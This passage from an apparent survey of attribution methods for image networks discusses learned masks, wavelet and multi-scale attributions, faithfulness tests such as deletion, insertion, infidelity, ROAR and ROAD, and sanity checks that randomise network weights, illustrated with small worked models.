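Part of ShapBPT's advantage came from the tests, because two of the four measures compared the high-scoring pixels with the outline of the object. Rashid and colleagues consider this fair because they applied the same test to every method, but regions that follow visible edges match an outline more easily whatever the network does. For one vision transformer, the other methods attributed much of the output to the background, while ShapBPT's maps focused on the object. ShapBPT may have correctly identified what the network used, or its tree may have hidden the network's use of the background. ShapBPT also improved the insertion and deletion scores, which are better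 evidence because they depend on the network's output.

### Learned masks

Instead of choosing regions in advance, one can let an optimiser find them. Fong and Vedaldi did this in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017). Their mask m has a value for each pixel, from 0 (remove) to 1 (keep), and Φ(x, m) is the picture with the removed pixels blurred or replaced by noise or a constant colour. With a penalty for roughness, the optimiser minimises

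f(Φ(x, m)) + λ₁ Σ (1 − mᵢ) + λ₂ TV(m)

The first term is the class score after the removal, so it favours masks that destroy the evidence for the class. The second penalises every removed pixel, which keeps the region small. The third is the mask's total variation. Without it, the optimiser could remove scattered pixels that only confuse the network, as in an adversarial attack. According to *Explaining by Removing*, the method also enlarges the mask from a low-resolution version and randomly shifts the image during optimisation.

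The smoothness term can change which mask is best. For model A and the picture (1, 1), with a baseline of zero and λ₁ = 0.1, the objective is 0.1 + λ₂ if the mask removes only x₁ and 0.2 if it removes both pixels. If λ₂ is 0.05, the best mask removes only x₁, the pixel the model uses. If λ₂ is 0.2, the best mask removes both and so also highlights x₂, which the model does not use.

Fong and Vedaldi checked that their masks did not depend on one kind of replacement. They simplified the masks and used them to replace parts of 5,000 photographs with a constant colour, noise or blur. The class probability fell quickly in all three cases.

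The size of the region still depends on λ₁ and λ₂, which have no natural values. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) fixes the area a instead and looks for the smooth mask of that area that keeps the output highest:

m_a = argmax f(m ⊗ x)

Here m ⊗ x is the image with only the region selected by the mask left intact. The extremal mask is the smallest one that keeps the output above a chosen threshold. The same method can find the region whose removal lowers the output most, which may be a different region. If a photograph shows two dogs and either is enough for the network to classify the image as "dog", the first mask needs to keep only one of them, while the second has to remove both.

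Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, also look for a region that is sufficient, but they try to preserve the output instead of maximising it. Their method, SEAMS, minimises

E[‖g(A(x̃)) − g(x)‖²] + λα

where g is the output to preserve, such as a class probability or an internal representation. The picture x̃ keeps the selected pixels and fills the rest with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the original. A makes random changes such as crops and shifts, so that the region has to work under slightly different conditions, and α controls how much of the picture the mask may keep. There is no total-variation term. Pixels compete for a limited budget, which makes the final masks nearly black and white.

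Trędowicz and colleagues found that different random starts produced similar masks. This consistency makes the method more dependable, but it doesn't show that the region a mask identifies is the only sufficient one. When inputs are redundant, there may be many such regions, and a single mask displays only one.

Other recent work searches for a fixed number of superpixels. Even choosing 8 out of 64 gives about 4.4 billion possible masks. A search that adds one region at a time can miss regions that matter only in combination. Gu, Wang and colleagues (*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, 2026) instead sample complete masks, keep the best, and make the regions in those masks more likely to be chosen in the next round. They found that small regions can break the evidence into fragments, while large ones merge parts of the object with the background.

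### Wavelets and frequencies

The unit of attribution need not be a set of pixels. A wavelet transform rewrites a picture as a list of coefficients, each of which describes detail of a certain size at a certain place. For two pixels, the simplest version replaces x₁ and x₂ with their average and half their difference, apart from a scaling factor. The pair (1, 0.8) has an average of 0.9 and a half-difference of 0.1, so the contributions are:

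| Model | Average | Half-difference |
|---|---|---|
| A: x₁ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B: (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C: x₁ − x₂ | 0 | 0.2 |

The average and the difference are uncorrelated, so marginal and conditional removal give the same scores here. The maps of A and B are as similar as their outputs, and all the attribution for the edge detector C goes to the difference. In real photographs, the average and difference of neighbouring pixels are nearly independent, so this advantage should partly hold there too, but wavelet coefficients from larger areas can still depend on each other.

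*Assessment of the Reliability of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* (2023) estimates how much each region of a picture's wavelet transform affects an image network's output. The method weakens or removes coefficients with many different masks, converts each result back into a picture and runs the network on it. The map can show, for instance, that a prediction depends on fine texture in one place and coarse shape in another. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) argues that wavelets are more informative than pixels because they separate edges and textures by size and direction. In sound recordings, they separate sudden bursts from slow changes.

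Fourier components are less suitable for locating objects because each one is a wave across the whole image. A component's score shows how fine the relevant detail is, but not where it is.

### Fog forecasts at three scales

The FogNet study shows how much the choice of unit can matter. FogNet predicts fog at an airport on the Texas coast 24 hours ahead, using a stack of 384 weather maps, each 32 by 32 cells, in five groups of related variables. In *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models*, Krell, Kamangir and colleagues (2023) shuffled parts of this input among 2,229 test cases and measured how much forecasting skill the network lost. They shuffled small blocks within each map, then whole maps, then whole groups. To compare the results, they added up the scores of the smaller units in each group.

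| Unit shuffled | Surface moisture, visibility and vertical air movement | Temperature and humidity at different heights |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | most important group | almost no importance |
| Whole maps | most important group | some importance |
| Whole groups | least important group | considerable importance |

Someone who saw only the results for blocks might have removed the temperature and humidity group to simplify the network. But an earlier study had found that every group contributed to the network's performance.

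Krell and colleagues give a meteorological explanation for the difference. The temperature at one height predicts fog poorly, but a rise in temperature with height makes fog more likely, and the network can detect such a rise only from several maps together. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because a network that subtracted one temperature from another would lose skill when either was shuffled, just as model C depends on each of its pixels. The tiny scores for blocks suggest that the network detects the pattern from many cells and can do without most of them.

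The ranking of the groups is also uncertain. Shuffling ranked them differently from retraining the network without each group, and differently from a version of the Shapley value that measures loss of skill. The scores for blocks took 80 hours to compute. Three runs produced attribution maps with little similarity, although the totals for each weather map were fairly consistent.

### Comparing maps by neighbourhood

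If neighbouring pixels are almost interchangeable, a comparison of two maps shouldn't count a shift of one pixel as complete disagreement. A common measure takes the k highest-scoring pixels of each map, S and T, and calculates the share they have in common, |S ∩ T|/k. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, allow near misses:

|N_w(S) ∩ T| / k and |S ∩ N_w(T)| / k

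where N_w(S) contains every pixel within w rows and w columns of a pixel in S. They compared maps of a flower before and after someone had altered the picture to disturb its map. The maps shared only 14% of their top 1,000 pixels. With w = 1, the two tolerant measures were 25% and 37%, and with w = 2 they were 40% and 62%. For Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50, random changes to the picture left an average overlap of 26%, which rose to 71% with w = 3.

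Part of this increase is due to chance. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, two random sets of 1,000 pixels would share about 2%. With w = 3, a pixel counts as matched if the other set has a pixel anywhere in the 49-pixel window around it, and the expected score rises to about 62%. The top pixels of real maps usually lie closer together, which lowers the chance level, but a tolerant score means little unless it is compared with that level. Kamath and colleagues also propose choosing top pixels that lie apart, which makes their windows cover more of the picture and raises chance agreement further.

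Tolerance is appropriate for testing whether two maps highlight the same object, but not for testing which of two neighbouring sensors a model uses, because a map that highlights x₁ and one that highlights x₂ would count as identical.

### Do the groups impose the answer?

Critics can object that the choice of groups determines what the map shows. This is true in one respect, because a superpixel that contains both pixels of the edge detector hides the opposite signs of their contributions.

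Once the replacement is fixed, a region's score measures how the network responds to the region's removal, however the boundary was drawn. But the score applies to the region as a whole, so it is a mistake to colour every pixel inside as if each contributed equally. An analyst can check whether the boundaries matter by moving the grid half a cell or by using random regions of the same size. If the important area stays in the same place, the original boundaries did not create it.

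Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) made a similar check in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. They averaged attribution scores within squares, superpixels or the regions of an anatomical atlas, then ranked the regions to find out whether a model relied on signs of a patient's sex. Their correlations between models were stable across partitions. This is only partly reassuring, because they used the regions to summarise finished maps, not to decide what to remove from the picture.

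Krell and colleagues recommend reporting maps at several scales and treating each as the answer to a different question. The evidence is local if a small region matters as much as the larger one around it, and spread out if every small region scores near zero but the whole matters. They keep the maps separate because adding them together, as Hajiyan did with LIME maps, would hide the scale at which each region mattered.

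Computing attributions at several scales still can't show which pixels a network uses. Under conditional removal, removing x₁ from (1, 1) hardly changes the output of A or B, and removing both pixels lowers each output by 1. The results for A and B are nearly the same, although A uses one pixel and B uses two. Nested regions also miss combinations of distant parts, such as a cat's ears and tail, and 64 regions have more than 10¹⁹ possible combinations, too many to test. Removing larger regions is also a problem because more of the image must be filled in with made-up content.

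When attributions at different scales conflict, the right scale depends on the decision. A forecaster deciding whether to keep collecting a variable needs the score for the whole group, while an engineer worried about one faulty sensor needs the score for that sensor.

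## Testing whether a map is faithful to the model

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between maps of the same prediction was below 0.5. Faithfulness is how accurately a map represents the model's behaviour. Since nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary trained network, most tests change the input and check whether the output responds as the map predicts. When inputs are correlated, these tests have the same problem as removal methods, because the tester has to replace whatever the test removes.

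### The main tests

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion scores together with RISE. With S_k for the k highest-scoring pixels, each score is the average class probability as k grows:

deletion = average over k of f(x without S_k)

insertion = average over k of f(x with only S_k)

A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Petsiuk and colleagues preferred these tests to comparisons with human-drawn outlines because a network may recognise a car by the road under it, in which case a correct map would highlight the road.

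Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels. The faithfulness correlation, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define, also uses the sizes of the scores. It draws many random sets S of the same size and calculates

corr(Σ φᵢ over i in S, f(x) − f(x without S))

Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, allows any change I to the input, not only removal:

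infidelity = E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Infidelity is the mean squared error of the map's predictions, so lower is better. Doubling every score in a map leaves the correlation unchanged but usually changes the infidelity.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models. They apply to a set R of inputs that an explanation picks out as important, such as the ten highest-scoring words:

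sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

A good map has a low sufficiency score, meaning that R alone nearly preserves the output, and a high comprehensiveness score, meaning that the output falls when R is removed.

### Replacements and correlated neighbours

Replacing x₂ with its mean lowers Model B's output at (1, 1) by 0.5, but conditional removal lowers it by only 0.025. The comprehensiveness of {x₂} therefore differs by a factor of 20 between the two removal methods, although the model, the picture and the explanation are the same.

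Model A uses only x₁, so a correct map ranks x₁ first. Replacing deleted pixels with the mean gives a deletion score at (1, 1) of 0.33 for the correct order and 0.67 for the wrong one. These scores clearly separate the maps, but the test relies on pairs such as (0, 1), which real images almost never contain. Replacing each deleted pixel with its expected value given the remaining pixel keeps the inputs close to real images, but the scores become 0.65 and 0.67, which barely distinguish the maps.

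Infidelity has the same problem. For a linear model with weights w, it equals E[(I · (φ − w))²]. Suppose someone submits model B's gradient, (0.5, 0.5), as the map of model A, and the changes to the two pixels each have variance 1. The infidelity is 0.5 if the changes are independent, but 0.025 if they have a correlation of 0.95, like the pixels themselves. Yeh and colleagues argue that removing randomly scattered pixels from a photograph tells us little, because the surrounding pixels preserve most of the information. Their image tests remove whole squares instead.

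The shape of a map also affects its score. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better at deletion and more spread-out maps do better at insertion. This fits the control experiment by Muzellec and colleagues, which used random dots and blobs. *Making Sense of Dependence* treats deletion as the better test because its first steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts far from it. If a study reports only one of the two scores, the top method may have won only because the shape of its maps suits that score.

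### Removing pixels and retraining

A network's accuracy may fall after a removal because the removed pixels mattered or because it has never seen pictures with holes. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, try to separate these causes with a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a map for every picture in the training and test sets.
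2. Replace the highest-scoring share of the pixels in each picture, such as 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.

They repeated the training five times for each setting, on three large sets of photographs. Their results strongly support retraining. When they removed 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures at random, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a retrained network reached 63.5%. This suggests that most of the fall came from the original network's unfamiliarity with pictures that had pixels removed.

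Surprisingly, removing the pixels ranked highest by the gradient, Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad generally lowered accuracy no more than removing random pixels, and often less. Only VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging did much better than random selection.

Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the new network can learn to use whatever remains. Suppose the label is whether x₁ is positive. If ROAR removes x₁ from every picture, a new model can use the sign of x₂ instead and be right 90% of the time. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until a whole set of redundant inputs is gone. They remove different shares of the pixels and look for a sudden drop, but the drop doesn't show which of the redundant inputs the original network used.

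Their own artificial example shows how far the two questions can diverge. It has 16 inputs:

x = a · z/10 + d · η + ε/10

The label is whether z is positive. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four inputs contain the signal z, but all 16 contain the disturbance η. Hooker and colleagues ranked the 12 uninformative inputs first and removed inputs in that order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which they regard as a flaw in the test because a bad ranking scored well. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they began removing the informative inputs.

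But the 12 inputs are suppressor variables. The best linear model gives them weight to cancel η, so the original model did depend on them. The four informative inputs contain η in different proportions, so the retrained model can cancel most of it using those inputs alone. The test without retraining therefore correctly detected the original model's dependence on the 12 inputs, while ROAR showed that they aren't necessary for a model trained on this data. *GANMEX* (2020) likewise describes ROAR as more an indicator of a dataset's key features than a measurement of one particular model.

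### Information in the shape of the holes

Retraining in ROAR lets the new network learn from the holes left by the removed pixels. For example, if the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right of a picture, removing the pixels that a good map highlights will remove the object, but the new network can still get the answer from the position of the hole. ROAR then gives the good map a bad score.

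In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured this leak on CIFAR-10 by training networks on only the positions of the removed pixels. When one attribution method chose the pixels, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for full pictures. Randomly chosen positions contain no information about the class, so the leak may partly explain why gradient maps did worse than random ones in ROAR.

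Noisy linear imputation fills in missing pixels so that the gaps are hard to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, their equations depend on each other, so the method solves them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their exact averages. The method relies on the correlation between neighbouring pixels, which in CIFAR-10 is 0.89 for direct neighbours and 0.82 for diagonal ones.

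Rong and colleagues compared rankings of eight attribution methods. In the table, 1 means that two rankings were identical, and 0 means that they were unrelated.

| Rankings compared | Average colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores removed first or lowest first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest scores removed first or lowest first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
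| With or without retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with the average colour, SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients ranked worst of four related methods if the highest-scoring pixels were removed first, and best if the lowest-scoring pixels were removed first. With the new filling, it ranked best in both orders. Since retraining no longer changed the rankings much, Rong and colleagues dropped it. The resulting test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), takes less than 1% of ROAR's computing time and has the advantage of testing the original network rather than a retrained one.

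Better agreement between tests doesn't prove that they are right, because they may share a bias. When pixels are redundant, ROAD has the same weakness as conditional removal. For example, removing x₁ from (1, 1) barely changes model A's output. The edge detector C has the opposite problem, because filling either pixel of (1, 0.8) from the other makes the two equal, apart from the noise, and the whole output of 0.2 disappears.

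### A preference for blurred maps

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) show in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that both tests tend to favour smooth maps. They first ran ROAR on bird photographs with two kinds of random removal that don't depend on the network. The table gives the accuracy after retraining.

| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
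| 90% | 62% | 5% |

A retrained network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but it can't recover the middle of a large missing block. ROAR therefore gives a random rectangle a far higher score as a map than random dots.

They then blurred real maps slightly, using a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of one pixel. This improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Across methods, the total variation of the maps before blurring accounted for 82 to 95% of the differences in ROAR accuracy. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also reports that smoothing one method's maps raised its ROAR result to about Grad-CAM's level.

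Song and colleagues point out that, by the data processing inequality, blurring a map can't add information about the network. They also prove that a map can get a better ROAR score after losing all its information about the model. In their example, the label equals the first of two independent pixels. Removing that pixel reduces accuracy after retraining as much as possible, so a map that always highlights it gets the best possible score, whatever the model uses.

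Still, the improvement after blurring doesn't prove bias by itself, because a blurred map may estimate each region's contribution better even though it contains less information. The comparison of rectangles and dots is stronger evidence of bias, since neither contains any information about the network. Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation alongside ROAR scores. Testing a shifted copy of each map would also be a useful control, since the copy is about equally smooth but highlights the wrong places.

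### Averaging maps of nearby inputs

A theorem by Yeh and colleagues might seem to justify smoothing. Let Φ(x) be the map for input x, and let k(x, z) be weights that favour inputs z close to x and add up to 1. The averaged map is

Φ_k(x) = ∫ Φ(z) k(x, z) dz

With Gaussian weights and gradient maps, this is SmoothGrad. The theorem states that

infidelity of Φ_k at x ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of Φ at the nearby inputs z

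Both constants are measured relative to the error that the nearby maps make when they predict the model's responses at x. C₁ is how much the responses differ between x and the nearby inputs, relative to that error. It is small if the model's responses vary less than its maps do. C₂ is the share of the squared error that remains after averaging. It is at most 1, and it is small if the nearby maps' errors cancel.

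The bound guarantees that averaging helps only if C₂ is less than 1 − 2√C₁. For instance, if C₁ is 0.01 and C₂ is 0.5, the factor is 0.625. Yeh and colleagues state the condition as C₁ ≤ 1/√2, but the denominator is positive only if C₁ is below ¼, so the bound is useless for larger values or at ¼ itself. The bound is also stated in terms of the average infidelity at nearby inputs, which they expect to be close to the infidelity at x.

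In their experiments, SmoothGrad reduced the infidelity of gradient maps of handwritten digits from 4.12 to 1.84. It also made the maps more stable, cutting the largest change in a map after a small change to the input from 0.86 to 0.23. On ImageNet, where they multiplied the gradients by the input and removed squares from the images, infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24.

The theorem concerns averaging the maps of different inputs, not the scores of neighbouring pixels, so it is about stability rather than spatial smoothness. Averaging across inputs leaves model C's gradient map unchanged, with an infidelity of zero. Averaging the two neighbouring scores produces a blank map, whose infidelity is 0.1 if the changes to the pixels resemble real variation between images and 2 if the pixels change independently with variance 1.

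### Networks with known answers

Researchers can also test a map without removing pixels, by comparing it with a known answer. Many have trained networks on artificial pictures in which they know which pixels are relevant to the label, as in XAI-TRIS, but a network may not use all of those pixels. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that labelled every picture correctly but used only the objects near the edge, although the label also depended on objects in the centre.

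They therefore set the weights of a network by hand. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters and identifies which of several colours covers the most pixels. The first layers detect exact colours, and later ones count them. Every pixel of a coloured patch changes the count by the same amount, so the correct map gives all of these pixels scores of equal size, positive for the colour in question and negative for its competitors.

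Zhang and colleagues scored each map by how much of it lay on the relevant pixels and how many of those pixels it covered. Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed when the baseline was the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), but failed when it was pure black, (0, 0, 0), which looks almost the same. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. LIME's result depended on how it divided the picture into superpixels.

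The researchers also used the network to check three removal tests, one of which, Sensitivity-N, closely resembles the faithfulness correlation. They ranked the attribution methods by each test and by the known answer, once with the plain network and once with a version that responds unpredictably to colours it wasn't designed for, as a trained network might. The table shows how well the rankings agreed.

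| Test | Plain network | Network with unpredictable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

This is good evidence that unfamiliar replacements can mislead a removal test, especially insertion. It is weaker evidence about correlated neighbours, because the pixels in a patch all have the same colour but this network counts each one separately, whereas a trained network might recognise the patch from half of them. The correct answer is also defined here as a contribution relative to the background, so a gradient map could fail the test and still be right about sensitivity.

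Yeh and colleagues used trained networks whose behaviour they could check. Each picture had an image of a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other. One network relied on the image and another on the caption. The caption network was 98% accurate with the caption alone and 50% accurate with the image alone. Sixteen people looked at attribution maps and guessed which half the network used. They were right 88% of the time with the map that minimised infidelity and about half the time with three gradient-based maps. The comparison favoured the infidelity-minimising map, because Yeh and colleagues had optimised it for removing these same two halves.

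### Breast scans

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, examined how the choice of replacement affects the deletion test on medical images. They trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and made attribution maps for 116 test scans. They ran the deletion test with four ways of removing patches. Black and white were values far outside the range of the scans. Attention masking stops the transformer from using the removed patches, without replacing them. The table shows deletion scores for a random order and three methods. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights and gradients across layers, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

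| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout came first and second with every replacement, and the differences between them were well within the margin of error. For the best methods, then, the table hardly supports Poolpol and colleagues' conclusion that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement. The replacement had a much larger effect on the gap between the methods and chance. With black patches, even a random order destroyed the prediction quickly, so the test could barely distinguish a good map from a meaningless one.

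The study also found that it is unfair, in a way that is easy to overlook, to compare methods that make a map for one class with methods that make the same map for all classes, such as plain attention maps. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion score under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 of the last layer's attention, so much of its lead had come from using class-specific maps.

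Attention masking is probably the best of the four replacements, but it works only for transformers. Nearby patches may also still reveal what a masked patch contained. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, so the results may not hold for more accurate classifiers.

### Tests that contradict each other

Even with the replacement fixed, the tests can disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their example has four features, all equal to 1, with a baseline of 0 and an output of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. If only two features remain, the output is

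- 1 with features 1 and 2
- 7 with features 2 and 3
- 6 with features 3 and 4
- 5 with features 1 and 4

Infidelity here compares each score with the effect of removing that feature alone. The other two tests use the two highest-scoring features.

| Map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
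| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each map does best on one test. The model is an ordinary one, in that adding a feature never lowers its output. Features 3 and 4 behave like neighbouring pixels that can stand in for each other. Removing one of them lowers the output by 2 or 1, depending on which, but removing both lowers it by 19. Comprehensiveness detects this joint effect, but a test that removes one feature at a time does not.

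Shanklin and colleagues argue that such results don't show that two of the tests are broken, because each test checks a different claim about the model and "faithful" doesn't specify which one. They apply this to the notices American lenders must send to people they turn down for credit, which list the main reasons. The choice of test must then be justified by the notice's purpose and the rules that govern it, as well as by mathematics.

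### Matching the test to the question

Infidelity with tiny changes to single pixels is the natural test of sensitivity, and Yeh and colleagues proved that the gradient minimises it as the changes shrink to zero. If a user cares only about realistic changes, the test should use those instead, but it will then barely distinguish the gradients of A and B. Deletion with a grey patch is a poor test of sensitivity because a large change can have a very different effect from a small one.

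Contribution maps can be tested with deletion, insertion, the faithfulness correlation or comprehensiveness, using the same replacement that the map assumes. Otherwise a marginal Shapley map may score worse than a conditional one merely because the test replaced the removed features with realistic values. But a good score is less impressive when the test matches the map. Yeh and colleagues showed that occlusion scores and Shapley values each minimise infidelity for a particular kind of removal, up to multiplication by the input. A good score on such a test confirms that the program computed the intended quantity, not that the user needed it. Sufficiency suits a mask meant to contain enough evidence, and comprehensiveness suits a region meant to contain all of it.

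None of these tests measures association. ROAR comes closest because it measures how well the label can still be predicted from the data, but it can give a good score to a map that highlights a suppressor, such as the second sensor in the two-sensor example. It is easier to check an association map directly, by recalculating the covariances on new pictures. To find out whether the map describes the model and not just the task, an analyst can also randomise the network's weights and see whether the map changes.

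## Whether a map looks right to people, and whether it helps them

Plausibility is how well a map matches what people expect or find intuitive, whether or not it is faithful. Most people will find a map of a dog photograph convincing if it highlights the dog, even though they have compared the map only with the photograph and not with the network.

The most common measure of plausibility is overlap with the object. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, call this kind of agreement with human explanations coherence, and measure it on photographs that come with outlines of the objects. A standard overlap score is

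|S ∩ M| / |S ∪ M|

where S is the set of highlighted pixels and M the set of pixels in the object. Agreement with experts uses the same formula, with M as the region that a radiologist, for example, has marked.

Other measures concern only the map. Compactness is how little a viewer has to take in. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines it by cognitive effort, although in practice the formulas measure the size of the explanation. Total variation and compressed file size can both measure a map's visual order.

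A map that covers exactly half the dog gets the same overlap score, 0.5, as one that covers the whole dog and an equal area of grass. But Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, found that people more readily accept maps that cover too much than maps that cover too little.

### Tidy but wrong, scattered but right

A map can look right to people without showing what the network relies on. For example, Guided Backprop, a popular method, produces a neat outline of a bird in a photograph even when the network has random weights and so has learned nothing about birds.

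A faithful map can also look wrong. Researchers have deliberately trained networks to tell huskies from wolves by the snow or grass in the background. A faithful map for such a network highlights scattered patches of ground and barely overlaps the animal. Someone who chose between attribution methods by how much their maps overlap the animal would reject this map, even though it shows that the network relies on the background.

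### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned:

1. Make a map of a trained network's output.
2. Replace the weights in the top layer with random numbers and make the map again.
3. Continue downwards, one layer or block at a time, until all the weights are random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

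For Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, this took 17 steps. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact. In a separate test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. They then compared the maps from these networks with those from normally trained ones.

Randomizing the network's weights substantially changed gradient and Grad-CAM maps but barely changed Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps, even when every weight was random. Guided Backprop passes the gradient backwards through the network but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by a Grad-CAM map.

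For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but only if the comparison kept the signs of the scores. People could still see the bird in the maps because both methods multiply the gradient by the image.

Edges can appear in a gradient map without any training, as Adebayo and colleagues show for a network with one convolutional layer. A simpler network takes a long row of pixels and returns the sum of max(0, xᵢ − 0.5xᵢ₊₁) over the row. Suppose the left half has brightness 1 and the right half has brightness 5. Within each half, every unit is active and each pixel has a gradient of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. At the border, one unit is inactive because 1 − 2.5 is negative. This gives the last dark pixel a gradient of −0.5 and the first bright pixel a gradient of 1, so the border stands out.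 The weights 1 and −0.5 were arbitrary, and many others would also reveal the border.

Maps that highlight edges are persuasive because edges outline the objects in an image. An edge detector, which uses no network, highlights the beak and wings that a person would name as evidence for "bird". Adebayo and colleagues warn that this puts viewers at risk of confirmation bias.

### Objections to the randomisation test

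Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result of a sanity check depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that highlight it, and the trained network's map would be correct. So they designed tasks in which the correct map should look different. In one, the network had to say whether the lower half of a digit was missing. In another, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and the trained network's map highlighted the espresso.

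This shows that Guided Backprop depends at least partly on the model. It doesn't help someone with an ordinary photograph of one bird, because the map of a trained network still looks like the map of a random one. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a map should depend on the model, but they consider the test too weak to choose between methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way the test compares maps. One common measure, structural similarity, contains the factor

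(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in matching patches of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the variances are equal and C is negligible, this is simply the correlation. Two maps of pure static therefore have a similarity near zero, which the test counts as the best possible result. A noisy method can pass because it is noisy.

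Their second objection is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, whether its weights are trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank in both cases. When Binder and colleagues randomised only the upper layers of VGG-16, faces, hats and the outline of a fish stayed prominent in the maps, while water and grass stayed faint.

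They also found that Guided Backprop did much better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients on a test that replaces regions with blurred ones. Removal tests can favour smooth maps, so this result is weaker support than it seems. The argument about lower layers is sound, but it doesn't explain why Guided Backprop maps changed so little when every layer was randomised. A method whose maps change this little when the user's own network is randomised, on the user's own pictures, is a poor choice for debugging that network. Passing the randomisation test is much weaker evidence about a method than failing it, and the size of the change shouldn't be used to rank methods.

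### Settings and colours

Some methods produce different maps for the same network and image when their settings change. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested seven methods for this. LIME's map changed with the random seed. In occlusion maps of a burning match, the area of positive evidence grew with the size of the occluding patch. Learned masks became more scattered as the blur used to remove pixels widened. Averages over a whole dataset can hide these differences, because the accuracy scores stay similar while individual maps change.

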